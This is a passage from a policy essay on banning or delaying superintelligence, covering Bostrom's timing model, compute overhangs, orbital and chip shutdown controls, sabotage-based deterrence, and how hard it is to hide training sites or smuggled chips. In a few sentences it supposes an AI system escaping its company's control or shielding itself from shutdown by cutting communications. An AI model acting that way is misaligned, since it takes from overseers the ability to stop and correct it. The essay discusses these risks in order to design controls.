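Tegmark replies that a law need not define superintelligence. It could require developers to show independent experts that a system's harms are acceptably small, as drug companies must. Ball calls this a licensing regime and points out that aviation regulators check specific things, such as the materials in a turbine, rather than asking for proof that an aeroplane will never crash. A similar regime for AI would need experts to know which features make a superintelligence safe, which they do not yet know.

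Koopman and Frazier, in *The problem with pausing data centers* (2026), criticise a proposed American pause on data centres. They argue that limiting compute "rations progress through politics" and gives politicians the power to do the rationing. The objection also applies to the draft treaty, because American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve every medium-sized training run.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that restricting AI to a few companies would make many applications depend on the same models. One flaw could then affect them all, as when worms spread through computers running Windows. This is a better argument against licensing a few developers than against a ban that applies to everyone.

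Supporters of a ban reply that it would also bar governments from building superintelligence. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz denies that the only choices are a race and a world authority with unchecked power. According to Mowshowitz, Ball said he would not have commented if the 2025 statement had opposed superintelligence forever. Ball objected to the promise to lift the ban once scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, because someone would have to do the research. If researchers could learn enough from models below the cap, no privileged group would need to build anything larger.

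### Lives lost by waiting

A permanent ban would avoid Ball's cartel but give up the benefits of superintelligence forever. Castro argues that more capable AI could bring medical breakthroughs and lower costs for families, while many of the worst dangers remain speculative. Kaplan gives the example of self-driving cars, which could reduce the toll of road accidents by 80 to 90%. Those accidents kill more than a million people a year.

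The draft treaty would allow self-driving cars and could make exceptions for medicine. The benefits lost to a ban would depend on how much specialised AI can achieve without superintelligence.

Bostrom has examined the harm from delaying superintelligence in more detail. About 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year, and a superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The operation might kill the patient at once, but the disease will be fatal if left untreated.

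In the simplest model, people alive today have 40 more years on average. With a successful superintelligence, their risk of dying each year would fall to that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving an average of 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

That is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

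Waiting could still be better if safety research reduced the risk in the meantime. Bostrom's formula for the best delay, in years, is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk of extinction from launching now, and r is the rate at which research reduces it. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. The formula gives these results:

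| Risk if launched now | Research cuts the risk by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No delay | No delay | 1.6 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9 years | 4 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 5 years |

In Bostrom's model, a halt lasting decades makes sense only if disaster is very likely and safety research is slow. The treaty's drafters expect disaster and think the research may take a long time, so someone who agrees with them could accept the model and still support a long halt.

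Häggström objects that the model counts only people now alive and leaves out concern for future generations. He also guesses that most people would not accept even a 1% chance of extinction in exchange for a life of a thousand years. He thinks a solid majority of the world should consent before anyone builds superintelligence.

In a 2003 paper, Bostrom took future generations into account and found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. His new paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, deliberately sets those generations aside. In an online discussion of the paper, he says that this is not the standpoint he would endorse all things considered. He has not withdrawn the earlier argument, and the new paper recommends no particular policy.

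### A jump when the ban ends

Bostrom also warns that a ban could make the eventual arrival of superintelligence more dangerous. If a ban stopped large training runs while factories kept making chips and researchers kept improving algorithms, unused capacity would build up, which researchers call an overhang. When the ban ended, developers could use all the new chips and methods at once. AI would then advance much faster than it would have without the ban, and society would have had no chance to adapt to the systems in between. If the ban lasted long enough, dangerous models might run on ordinary consumer hardware, where nobody could control them.

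The draft treaty tries to prevent a sudden jump in AI capability when the ban ends by restricting research on algorithms and on more efficient chips. If that research continued in secret at the rate the drafters assume for open research, five years of it would make each chip more than 200 times as effective for training. The treaty does less to limit the number of chips, because factories could keep making them for monitored sites. If the two governments ended the ban by agreement, they could raise the cap in small steps, but if the treaty collapsed, they might start using the whole stock immediately.

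A permanent ban would avoid the jump, but Bostrom fears that outcome too. Under a strict worldwide ban, no country could continue the work and show that it was safe, so a temporary halt might become permanent. However, Bostrom thinks a well-verified international ban might keep AI development from moving into the military, which is a danger of national bans with exemptions for national security.

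Bostrom would prefer to develop the technology quickly and pause briefly just before fully deploying it, when researchers could study the actual system. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced at that point, the two countries might suspend large training runs for a fixed time while inspectors checked that their biggest AI centres were idle. This would do less harm than a halt of several decades and leave a smaller overhang. But governments would have to recognise the dangerous stage before passing it, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone can.

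## The case for controlling chips, launches and companies, or relying on deterrence

Some people who fear superintelligence think that restricting large sites is the wrong way to prevent it. Leahy and Alfour point out that as algorithms improve, existing data centres can run more powerful models, so the danger could grow even if no new ones are built. They cite a model that may once have cost about $43,000 to train and now costs about $73. American companies could also build abroad, in places such as the United Arab Emirates or China. Governments might therefore regulate rocket launches, chips or companies instead. Or they might need no common rules, if rival states restrain one another by threatening to attack.

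### Launches

In *Escape Velocity*, Leicht expects governments to lose the control over AI that data centres give them as computing moves into orbit. Companies are running out of sites with quick, reliable power, and local communities increasingly refuse to host data centres. In a suitable orbit, solar panels are in sunlight all day and yield about four times as much energy as on the ground. Factories could produce satellites on a steady schedule, and no town or state could cut off their electricity.

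If launches become cheap enough, satellites would gradually replace data centres on the ground as old chips wear out. American law would still apply, but if a company ignored it, or an AI system escaped the company's control, officials could do little except seek a court order or shoot the satellites down. Leicht therefore wants governments to require remote monitoring and a shutdown system before companies launch enough chips to be dangerous. He also suggests a dead man's switch, which turns chips off when an expected signal stops arriving, so that an AI system could not protect itself by cutting off communications.

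Whoever controlled the shutdown system would have great power, so Leicht wants governments to decide in advance who may use it. Otherwise that power might fall to a few federal agencies and launch sites, such as Starbase in Texas, a company town whose mayor is a SpaceX executive. Local protesters would lose most of their influence, because national officials can more easily put security and economic growth ahead of public opposition.

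Leicht estimates that 250 launches could put a gigawatt of computing into orbit, or about 4 megawatts per launch. If each H100 draws 1.4 kilowatts, as on the ground, a 100-day training run of 10^26 FLOP would take the cargo of about ten rockets, giving regulators several chances to stop it. A run at the draft treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP would need only a tenth of one cargo, so regulators would have to check every rocket carrying AI chips to enforce that cap.

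Companies might also look for a launch site with looser rules. Leicht names Norway, Sweden, Scotland, New Zealand, Canada and Australia as democratic places with suitable coasts, and thinks those that can build launch sites should. That would make other countries less dependent on the United States, but more governments would then have to insist on a shutdown system.

Leicht has doubts about orbital computing because launches still cost too much, cooling the chips and linking them at high speed are difficult, and repairs are close to impossible. He admits that it might never work, and that anyone who bet everything on it would probably look silly in ten years. For the sake of argument, he still assumes that inference in orbit becomes very attractive and that training there is "fringe but doable" in the 2030s.

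If training stays on the ground, governments could still enforce a training cap there. Satellites that only ran finished models would put a ban at risk if those models could do AI research, as Leicht expects. If orbital computing fails, his proposal would impose little burden because there would be no satellites to regulate.

### Chips

A chip that needed regular permission to keep working would be equally restricted in Texas, the Gulf or orbit, so a regulator would have less need to find every building that houses chips. Leicht's shutdown system depends on this idea, and he notes that researchers already want similar features for an agreement between the United States and China.

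A government could make such features a condition of sale. This is most promising where a few companies make the chips and the buyers cannot make their own. A firmware update, which changes the software built into the hardware, might add some features to chips already in use.

In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, focuses on using such controls to keep large amounts of compute away from terrorists and rogue states. He treats preventing a powerful state from using that compute as a separate aim. A ban on superintelligence would have to do both. China and the United States could each leave the other's controls out of the chips they make themselves, so the two leading powers would still need to agree on any rules built into chips.

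### Companies

The American government has already put pressure on AI companies without entering a data centre. Leicht cites the Commerce Department's use of export controls and the Pentagon's use of a "supply chain risk" designation in its dispute with Anthropic.

This power comes partly from a company's need for skilled staff and customers, most of whom live under some government's law. Leicht expects both needs to shrink as AI agents take over research and developers sell to fewer, larger customers. A company with few staff would still have owners and be registered in some country, but a court order works only if the people in charge obey it.

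### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, describes a form of restraint that could begin without a treaty. They expect states to sabotage any rival's bid for superintelligence, leading to a stand-off they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because the victim could destroy the attacker in return.

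Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) set out the reasoning more fully in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. A country that alone had superintelligence might invent weapons that overcame its rivals' nuclear forces. If it lost control of the system, the rivals would be in danger too. Promises of peaceful use would not reassure them, so they would want to stop the project. At present they probably could, because the largest data centres are too big and too hot to put underground easily, security at most AI companies is poor, and the supply of advanced chips is fragile. A government that expected sabotage would have less reason to start such a project.

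Under this proposal, a worried state would begin with espionage, move on to covert sabotage and cyberattacks, and physically attack data centres only if those failed. The early steps would show how seriously the state took the project and leave time to negotiate. Hendrycks and colleagues also advise governments to put large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a wider war.

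Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, adds in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a government that favours deterrence should avoid the highest level of computer security, so that rivals could see what a project was doing and disrupt it without missiles. Delaney lists the opposite measures for governments that would rather race, including fortified data centres and training spread over many sites. Deterrence therefore depends on large, visible sites almost as much as a treaty does.

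Like the treaty's drafters, Hendrycks and Khoja cite American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

### Red lines and visibility

Hendrycks and Khoja propose making fully autonomous AI research, in which many AI systems design their successors without human help, the line a rival must not cross. Abecassis, one of the treaty's drafters, objects that such research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that under most projections it would take months or years. Delaney argues that a country could add chips and enlarge its training runs so gradually that no single step would seem to justify an attack.

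Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can also deter. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly where that limit lies. The comparison only partly supports their argument, because a rival might not notice a laboratory handing its last research tasks to machines, while everyone would notice if the American power grid failed.

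Jason Ross Arnold's main objection to deterrence in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) is that countries cannot easily see each other's AI progress. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a new algorithm may matter more and leave no visible trace. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and attack by mistake, or it might miss the discovery that gave China superintelligence. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised American officials in January 2025 even though their agencies had watched Chinese AI for years. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* contrasts this with the first Soviet nuclear test, which American and British aircraft detected by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters.

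Arnold also fears that spying could cause a crisis, because an agent who can observe a rival's project can often steal from it. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes war more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence. They expect the threat of sabotage to push governments towards inspections. Hendrycks has suggested that AI systems might examine a rival's code and report only whether it complied, keeping the code secret. Their reply is a good answer to someone who thinks a race is the only alternative to MAIM. But a treaty would put inspectors in place from the beginning, whereas under MAIM the threats would come first and reliable information might follow later.

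### The risk of war

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assess the strategy in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, written for RAND, an American research organisation. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Rehman and colleagues object that a government that gives in to the threat loses its AI project, which is roughly what it would lose in an attack, so it might as well continue and hope to succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that even a determined government would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow it down, and that it might choose safer methods if rivals threatened only the most dangerous ones.

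*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses game theory to show why nuclear deterrence may be a poor guide. Suppose that a first strike has a chance π of destroying the enemy's nuclear weapons. Let D be the damage if the enemy retaliates and I the cost of acting at all. Striking first is then worthwhile only if the prize is greater than

V* = [I + (1 − π) × D] / π

If D is 100 and I is 1, the prize must exceed 102 to justify a strike with an even chance of success, and 910 to justify one with a one-in-ten chance. Well-protected weapons therefore give both sides a strong reason to wait. In a race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, the loser would have no way to strike back, so waiting would no longer guarantee survival. The model supports the prediction that rivals will feel strong pressure to act,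 but gives little reason to expect them to escalate patiently, one step at a time.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that a government might accept the risk of nuclear war if it thought an American monopoly on powerful AI threatened its sovereignty. Some RAND researchers therefore prefer to make attacks less tempting. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller also propose making the industry more resilient in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026). But a more resilient industry would be harder to sabotage, which would weaken the threat that MAIM depends on.

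### How much time an attack would gain

A threat to destroy data centres is useful only if the damage would last. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* models attacks on each country's AI chips and finds that they would delay superintelligence by roughly one to five years. Even the loss of 90% of a country's compute would make little difference on its own, because chip factories add more compute each year than the year before. Attacks that also stopped chip production would cause a longer delay, but the victim's government could recover much of the lost time by giving most of the surviving chips to its leading company. No modelled attack in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by more than three years.

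An attacker would also have to hit several dozen sites belonging to a nuclear power. China would find this especially hard, because the United States has more data centres and China's forces have less reach. China would also damage its own supply if it attacked the factories it imports chips from.

The model assumes that the victim spends whatever it takes to keep to its original schedule. The delay would be longer if the government hesitated after an attack or investors refused to rebuild. The results are also relevant to the draft treaty, which permits military strikes as a last resort. A strike under the treaty might have a more lasting effect, because its members would control most of the factories that could replace the chips.

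### *AI 2040* and the rival's power to destroy

*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's plan for slower development, combines a treaty with a threat of destruction. In the plan, Kokotajlo and his colleagues describe a scenario they recommend but do not predict, in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Leicht notes that the plan and MAIM rest on a similar premise.

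As in the draft treaty, the two governments would trace chips and gather them in data centres that both could audit. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the group expects to trace 98.5% of existing chips. It estimates that a country that hid the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from them. Alexander doubts that any such agreement can last for ever, and points to New START, the nuclear arms treaty that Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026. The plan therefore allows AI to advance under a rising limit while researchers work on making it safe.

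Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* explains how the United States and China would hold each other to the deal. The United States would put almost all its data centres in Mongolia, and China would put its own in Canada, so that each country could easily destroy the other's. The chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the rival country to keep working. If one side cheated, the other would stop the messages and destroy the data centres. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, presents this as a way to make progress reversible.

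Forethought, a research organisation, is broadly sympathetic to the plan but warns that it would create a large overhang of chips. Total compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The planners estimate that each tenfold increase would make a runaway burst of AI progress about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2033, a burst that would otherwise have taken a year might take two weeks, and if it collapsed in 2040, the burst might take less than a day.

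Forethought also doubts that the victim of cheating would carry out its threat. If China destroyed American data centres, it would expect to lose its own, and both countries might also have to destroy their chip factories and automated industry, so China might prefer to join the race. Nuclear deterrence succeeds as long as nobody attacks, but this arrangement fails if one country cheats and the other does nothing. Forethought leans towards restricting chips and letting software improve slowly, which would leave less computing power that a cheating country could exploit.

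### What each approach requires

Launch controls will matter if orbital computing becomes cheap enough to replace much of the computing now done on the ground. Every country with a suitable launch site would then need to require a shutdown system that the satellite's owner could not disable. Controls built into chips will work only if an owner with tools and plenty of time cannot defeat them, and if there are too few uncontrolled chips for a dangerous project. Rules for companies will work only if governments are willing to enforce them while developers still depend on their staff and customers.

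For deterrence, Delaney estimates the probability of three conditions, taking the United States as the leader and China as the rival:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
- China then attacks American AI projects seriously enough to delay them by at least six months (about 60%).
- The United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

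Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that deterrence would slow development in this way. The figures are one researcher's judgement, and the last two assume that the earlier conditions hold. Delaney also stresses that the stand-off could last for years only if each country could verify what the other was doing. Even then, deterrence would mainly stop one country from racing ahead alone. Its supporters hope that the United States and China will develop superintelligence slowly together, which a ban would forbid.

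## Can a large training site on Earth be hidden or moved to a permissive country?

Both the draft treaty and a policy of deterrence require governments to know where their rivals keep large numbers of AI chips. Outsiders can already find many of the biggest sites from public records and commercial satellite images, though the owners have no reason to hide them.

### Signs of a large site

Data centres turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. The largest need so much cooling equipment that it stands beside the building or covers the roof, and from above it looks like rows of boxes with fans on top. According to the *Methodology* of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, the combination of cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation distinguishes a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory.

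Satellite images can also be used to estimate roughly how much power a site uses. Epoch's researchers count the cooling units and fans and compare them with the specifications of hundreds of products. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they estimated that seven cooling towers could remove 210.5 megawatts of heat, which almost exactly matched a permit. They expect 80% of their power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. But they once misidentified the type of cooler at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside to count, yet one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

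Permits and company records fill some of the gaps. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application gives the generators' number and capacity and sometimes includes blueprints. Epoch compared six sources on OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, which put the power of each building at between 139 and 190 megawatts. Few other countries publish as much, and a secret military project would publish nothing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, suggests also asking the companies that supply data centres for confidential records. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends images as an independent check because permits and company announcements are not reliable enough alone.

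Electricity records can reveal a large load that hardly changes between day and night, but cold stores, telephone exchanges and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads. American officials have counted 137 cryptocurrency sites, some as large as 500 megawatts. Inspectors would also need the electricity company to cooperate. Heat is useful mainly for checking a suspected site. Epoch sometimes uses thermal images from drones to see whether a finished building is operating, but a foreign government can keep drones out of its airspace.

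None of these signals shows what the chips are computing, but an employee might reveal it. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and staff interviews are likely to be effective. Large sites need many builders, technicians and suppliers, any of whom might talk.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) likens a combination of verification methods to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another. The comparison works best for large sites, because a smaller site has fewer fans, uses less power, leaves fewer records and employs fewer people, which weakens all the methods at once.

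### How small a site can be and still stand out

Epoch estimated that on 3 December 2026 its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The rest may not be hidden, because Epoch concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, mostly in the United States. It acknowledges that many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of compute. A government with spy satellites and sales records could find more sites, though the operators it was looking for would be trying to hide them.

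Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examined how the outward signs of a site fade as it gets smaller. They cite a test of software that looks for data centres in satellite images. The software recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts, which they estimate is enough for about 10,000 H100s, and missed all four smaller ones. They warn that their 10-megawatt detection limit depends on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

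The table combines their descriptions with the time each group of chips would need to complete a training run, assuming 40% utilisation as before.

| H100-equivalents at one site | Outward signs if nobody hides them | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Cooling and power equipment on an industrial scale | 7 hours | 1 month |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers that are unusual on such a small building | 3 days | 10 months |
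| 1,000 | Coolers like those on a hospital or hotel | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100 | Fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10 months | 79 years |

Satellite searches could therefore largely enforce a cap of 10^26 FLOP, because a site small enough to escape notice would take years to exceed it. They could not enforce the draft treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP, which 1,000 chips in an unremarkable building could reach in a month. These times assume a single site, but a violator might combine several through distributed training.

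Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could confidently rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the upper end of that range would be difficult to conceal. A site with 100,000 could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in a month, so even the looser cap would not be safe if a government were willing and able to hide a site that large.

For its plan to delay superintelligence until 2040, the AI Futures Project estimated how much compute China could hide. The group assumed that China would begin diverting chips a year before a deal and that the United States would enforce its side competently. It estimated with 80% confidence that, by the start of the deal, China could have between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of cheating. The median estimate was 1.5 million H100-equivalents. *Additional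 research for Plan A* reports that the group's members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

The estimate does not include the chance that someone would discover the chips later, so it doesn't show how long a secret project would last. A project of that size would be vulnerable to discovery because of the electricity it needs. Even if the chips were as efficient as those at the largest American sites, 1.5 million H100-equivalents would need more than a gigawatt, more than any known data centre uses for its computers. China would have to hide either the world's largest data centre or many smaller ones, each with its own staff and power supply.

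### Seabeds, ships and remote land

In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) considered whether a government could train a model on 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea. They think a government could supply the 150 to 200 megawatts required and cool the chips, but would have great trouble repairing them. When Meta trained a version of Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, and technicians have to fix many such faults by hand. Existing underwater data centers are also far smaller. Microsoft's main experiment, off Orkney, used 240 kilowatts, and a partly submerged site near Shanghai was using 2.3 megawatts in May 2026.

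Teague and colleagues conclude that only a rich government that valued secrecy above cost and speed might succeed. Outsiders would probably notice the specialised ships and shipyards during construction or maintenance, and a hidden site on land would be easier to build and run. Technicians could repair chips more easily on a surface ship, but satellites can follow ships, and one carrying 100,000 chips would need its own power station. Construction on remote land is also conspicuous because little else is being built there. Epoch's researchers confirmed the location of Amazon data centres in rural Mississippi after seeing a large area of freshly cleared ground.

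### Accounting for the chips

Inspectors could find out whether chips are missing without searching every building, by comparing the number that factories have made with the number that owners declare. If factories had made 20 million chips and inspectors could account for only 19 million, including those destroyed, they would know that a million were missing.

New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC makes most of the processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory. Inspectors could check one company's figures against another's, since a processor without memory is useless for training. Koopmanschap and Barten believe that governments could track new chips as the draft treaty proposes, and could stop production if that failed. They also think a secret factory for leading AI chips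 is not feasible today because it would be too large and complex.

Chips already in use are harder to account for. Epoch counted 20.2 million AI chips worldwide and could trace 15.7 million to the company that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, or 22%, Epoch attributes 1.1 million to China but to no particular company, and the rest belong to small companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten, who use Epoch's count, expect that further work would identify most of these owners, leaving around a million chips, or 5% of the total, unaccounted for.

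A million chips as fast as the H100 could carry out more than thirty 100-day training runs of 10^26 FLOP at the same time. The chips are probably scattered among many owners, most of whom have no plan to hide anything. The public figures are far too inaccurate to enforce a limit of sixteen chips, though a government could demand sales records that Epoch cannot see. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is, and at the time of that count, Epoch had matched only 15% of the chips to a particular site.

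If governments controlled every new chip, they would have to find only the chips that were missing at the start, and that stock would shrink as chips wore out. They could not rely on visits to declared sites to find these chips. International nuclear safeguards once concentrated on declared facilities and failed to detect major violations. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) reports that the strongest nuclear inspection systems have no known major failures, although they have faced only a few known attempts at serious cheating.

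### The record of export controls

American export controls are the closest thing to a real test of restricting where chips can be located. Since 2022, the United States has required a licence to export the fastest AI chips and has refused licences for China by default, according to *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), a fact sheet by C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit networks.

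Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI compute and a third of China's.

Epoch reached this figure in two ways. It added up the chips in known cases and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. It also estimated the number of sellers in China and how much each sold, which gave about 700,000. The first method depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is discovered. Epoch's median assumption is 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, with a range of 10% to 80%. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk had estimated a total of 452,000 chips, well within Epoch's range for the total.

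The prosecuted cases vary greatly in size:

- American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, which Epoch puts at about 80,000 chips. The indictment explicitly alleges that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025.
- In the Hao Global case, a plea deal indicates that 1,776 H100s reached China.
- The Janford Realtor case involved 400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip.

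Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's own checks accounted for only about 86,000 of them. Epoch includes the difference in its total of suspected cases but accepts that the missing chips may never have gone to China. American officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In November 2026, members of Congress were still trying to find out whether officials had mishandled the case (EconoTimes, *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case*, 2026). Tens of thousands of chips can therefore remain unaccounted for two years after investigators identify the company that imported them.

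The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases make up nearly 90% of the computing power in Epoch's list of suspected diversions. Public trade records reveal much less diversion. C4ADS (2026) used them to identify 50 diverted shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total, and considers these figures almost certainly too low.

The smuggled chips could support more than twenty 100-day training runs of 10^26 FLOP at once if the buyers brought them together. This record would be alarming if a treaty had to work the same way, but the controls are much weaker than the proposed treaty. The controls lack a worldwide chip registry and regular inspections, and selling the restricted chips inside China is legal. A Chinese government that had joined a treaty would be expected to close that market, though it could also protect a secret project of its own.

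The United States has not enforced its policy consistently either. It banned sales of Nvidia's H20, a less powerful chip designed for China, in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* later reported that the official in charge of export controls had pressed his staff to speed up approval of sales of the more powerful H200. A June brief by the Washington think tank FDD (2026) described a gap in the controls that may have let foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies buy restricted chips. The government's new guidance let companies that had bought chips without a licence keep using them until further notice.

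The Commerce Department tightened its policy in November, days after Nvidia's chief executive resigned over a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) reports that the new rule covers exports to foreign data centres that supply "significant volumes" of computing to companies from countries under an American arms embargo, including China. Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), quoting the *Wall Street Journal*, lists Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil as countries that would now need licences. EconoTimes reported that the rule took effect on 19 November, although Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) had reported a 90-day delay.

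### Permissive countries

The new rule addresses companies renting chips abroad, which would also be a problem under a ban. American controls had generally allowed a Chinese company to rent chips in Malaysia that it could not import.

At present most of the largest known sites are in the United States. Epoch AI tracks 96 AI data centres with a combined capacity of 15.1 gigawatts for their computers, and lists these as the five largest by power:

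| Site | Owner | Power for computers | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 946 MW | 1,112,000 |
| Stargate, Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Fairwater, Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |
| Nusajaya, Johor Bahru, Malaysia | DayOne | 473 MW | Fewer than 637,000 |

Epoch covers the United States more thoroughly than other countries, so its list exaggerates the American share. China is the other important host. It had about 9% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, if 660,000 H100-equivalents were 3% of the world's total and a third of China's. The owner of a site is often not its main user. For example, Amazon owns the New Carlisle site but built it for Anthropic. The terms of such deals are often secret.

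A country defying a ban would soon need more chips. The main makers of the chips, their memory and the machines for producing them are in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and the Netherlands. If those governments supported the ban, a country like Malaysia could not buy new AI chips or build a factory to make them. Its existing chips would wear out within several years, while countries enforcing the ban would add to their stocks. The companies running its data centres would also risk losing suppliers and customers in those countries.

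But a cut in supply takes years to have much effect, and a training run can finish long before then. The Nusajaya site has enough power for about 340,000 H100s, which could complete 10^26 FLOP in about nine days if they all worked on one run. A coalition that waited for a permissive country to start a forbidden run would have little time to do anything except shut down or attack the site. It would at least know where the site was, because a data centre of that size is hard to hide.

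The coalition would therefore do better to act before a permissive country acquires the chips. It could refuse to sell to countries outside the ban, as the draft treaty proposes, or attach conditions to each sale. The American rule of November 2026 uses the same leverage over countries that depend on imported chips, but a licence requirement cannot retrieve chips that a country already has. Governments would need to persuade the countries holding those chips to join the ban, buy the chips back, or have some way to disable them.

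This pressure would work less well on a country that makes its own AI chips. China already makes some, so it could keep adding compute even if every foreign supplier stopped selling to it. A ban could probably work even if Malaysia or Brazil refused to join, as long as the suppliers acted early enough, but it would need China's agreement.

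## Will dangerous training keep needing a large site?

A government would struggle to hide 100,000 AI chips on one site, so a location-based ban could work for as long as a dangerous system needs that many chips together. The largest training runs still do. Our World in Data, using Epoch AI's estimates, puts the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, the most of any model with a known figure. Training it in 100 days at 40% utilisation would take about 270,000 H100s and some 380 megawatts. About half of the notable models in Epoch's database, including many of the newest, have no compute estimate.

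These figures describe what companies choose to spend, which rises each year because they are competing to have the best model. A ban, however, has to account for the smallest amount of computation that could produce a dangerous system. Nobody knows that amount, but it falls as researchers find better methods. Developers are also learning to train one model at several sites, and they are moving computation out of the initial training run, which is the part a simple cap would measure.

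### The same ability from less computation

One model is more efficient than another if it reaches the same performance with less computation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which probably took less computation to train than GPT-4.5 but beats it on a range of tests, including one with PhD-level science questions. Such gains come from better network designs, data and ways of adjusting the weights.

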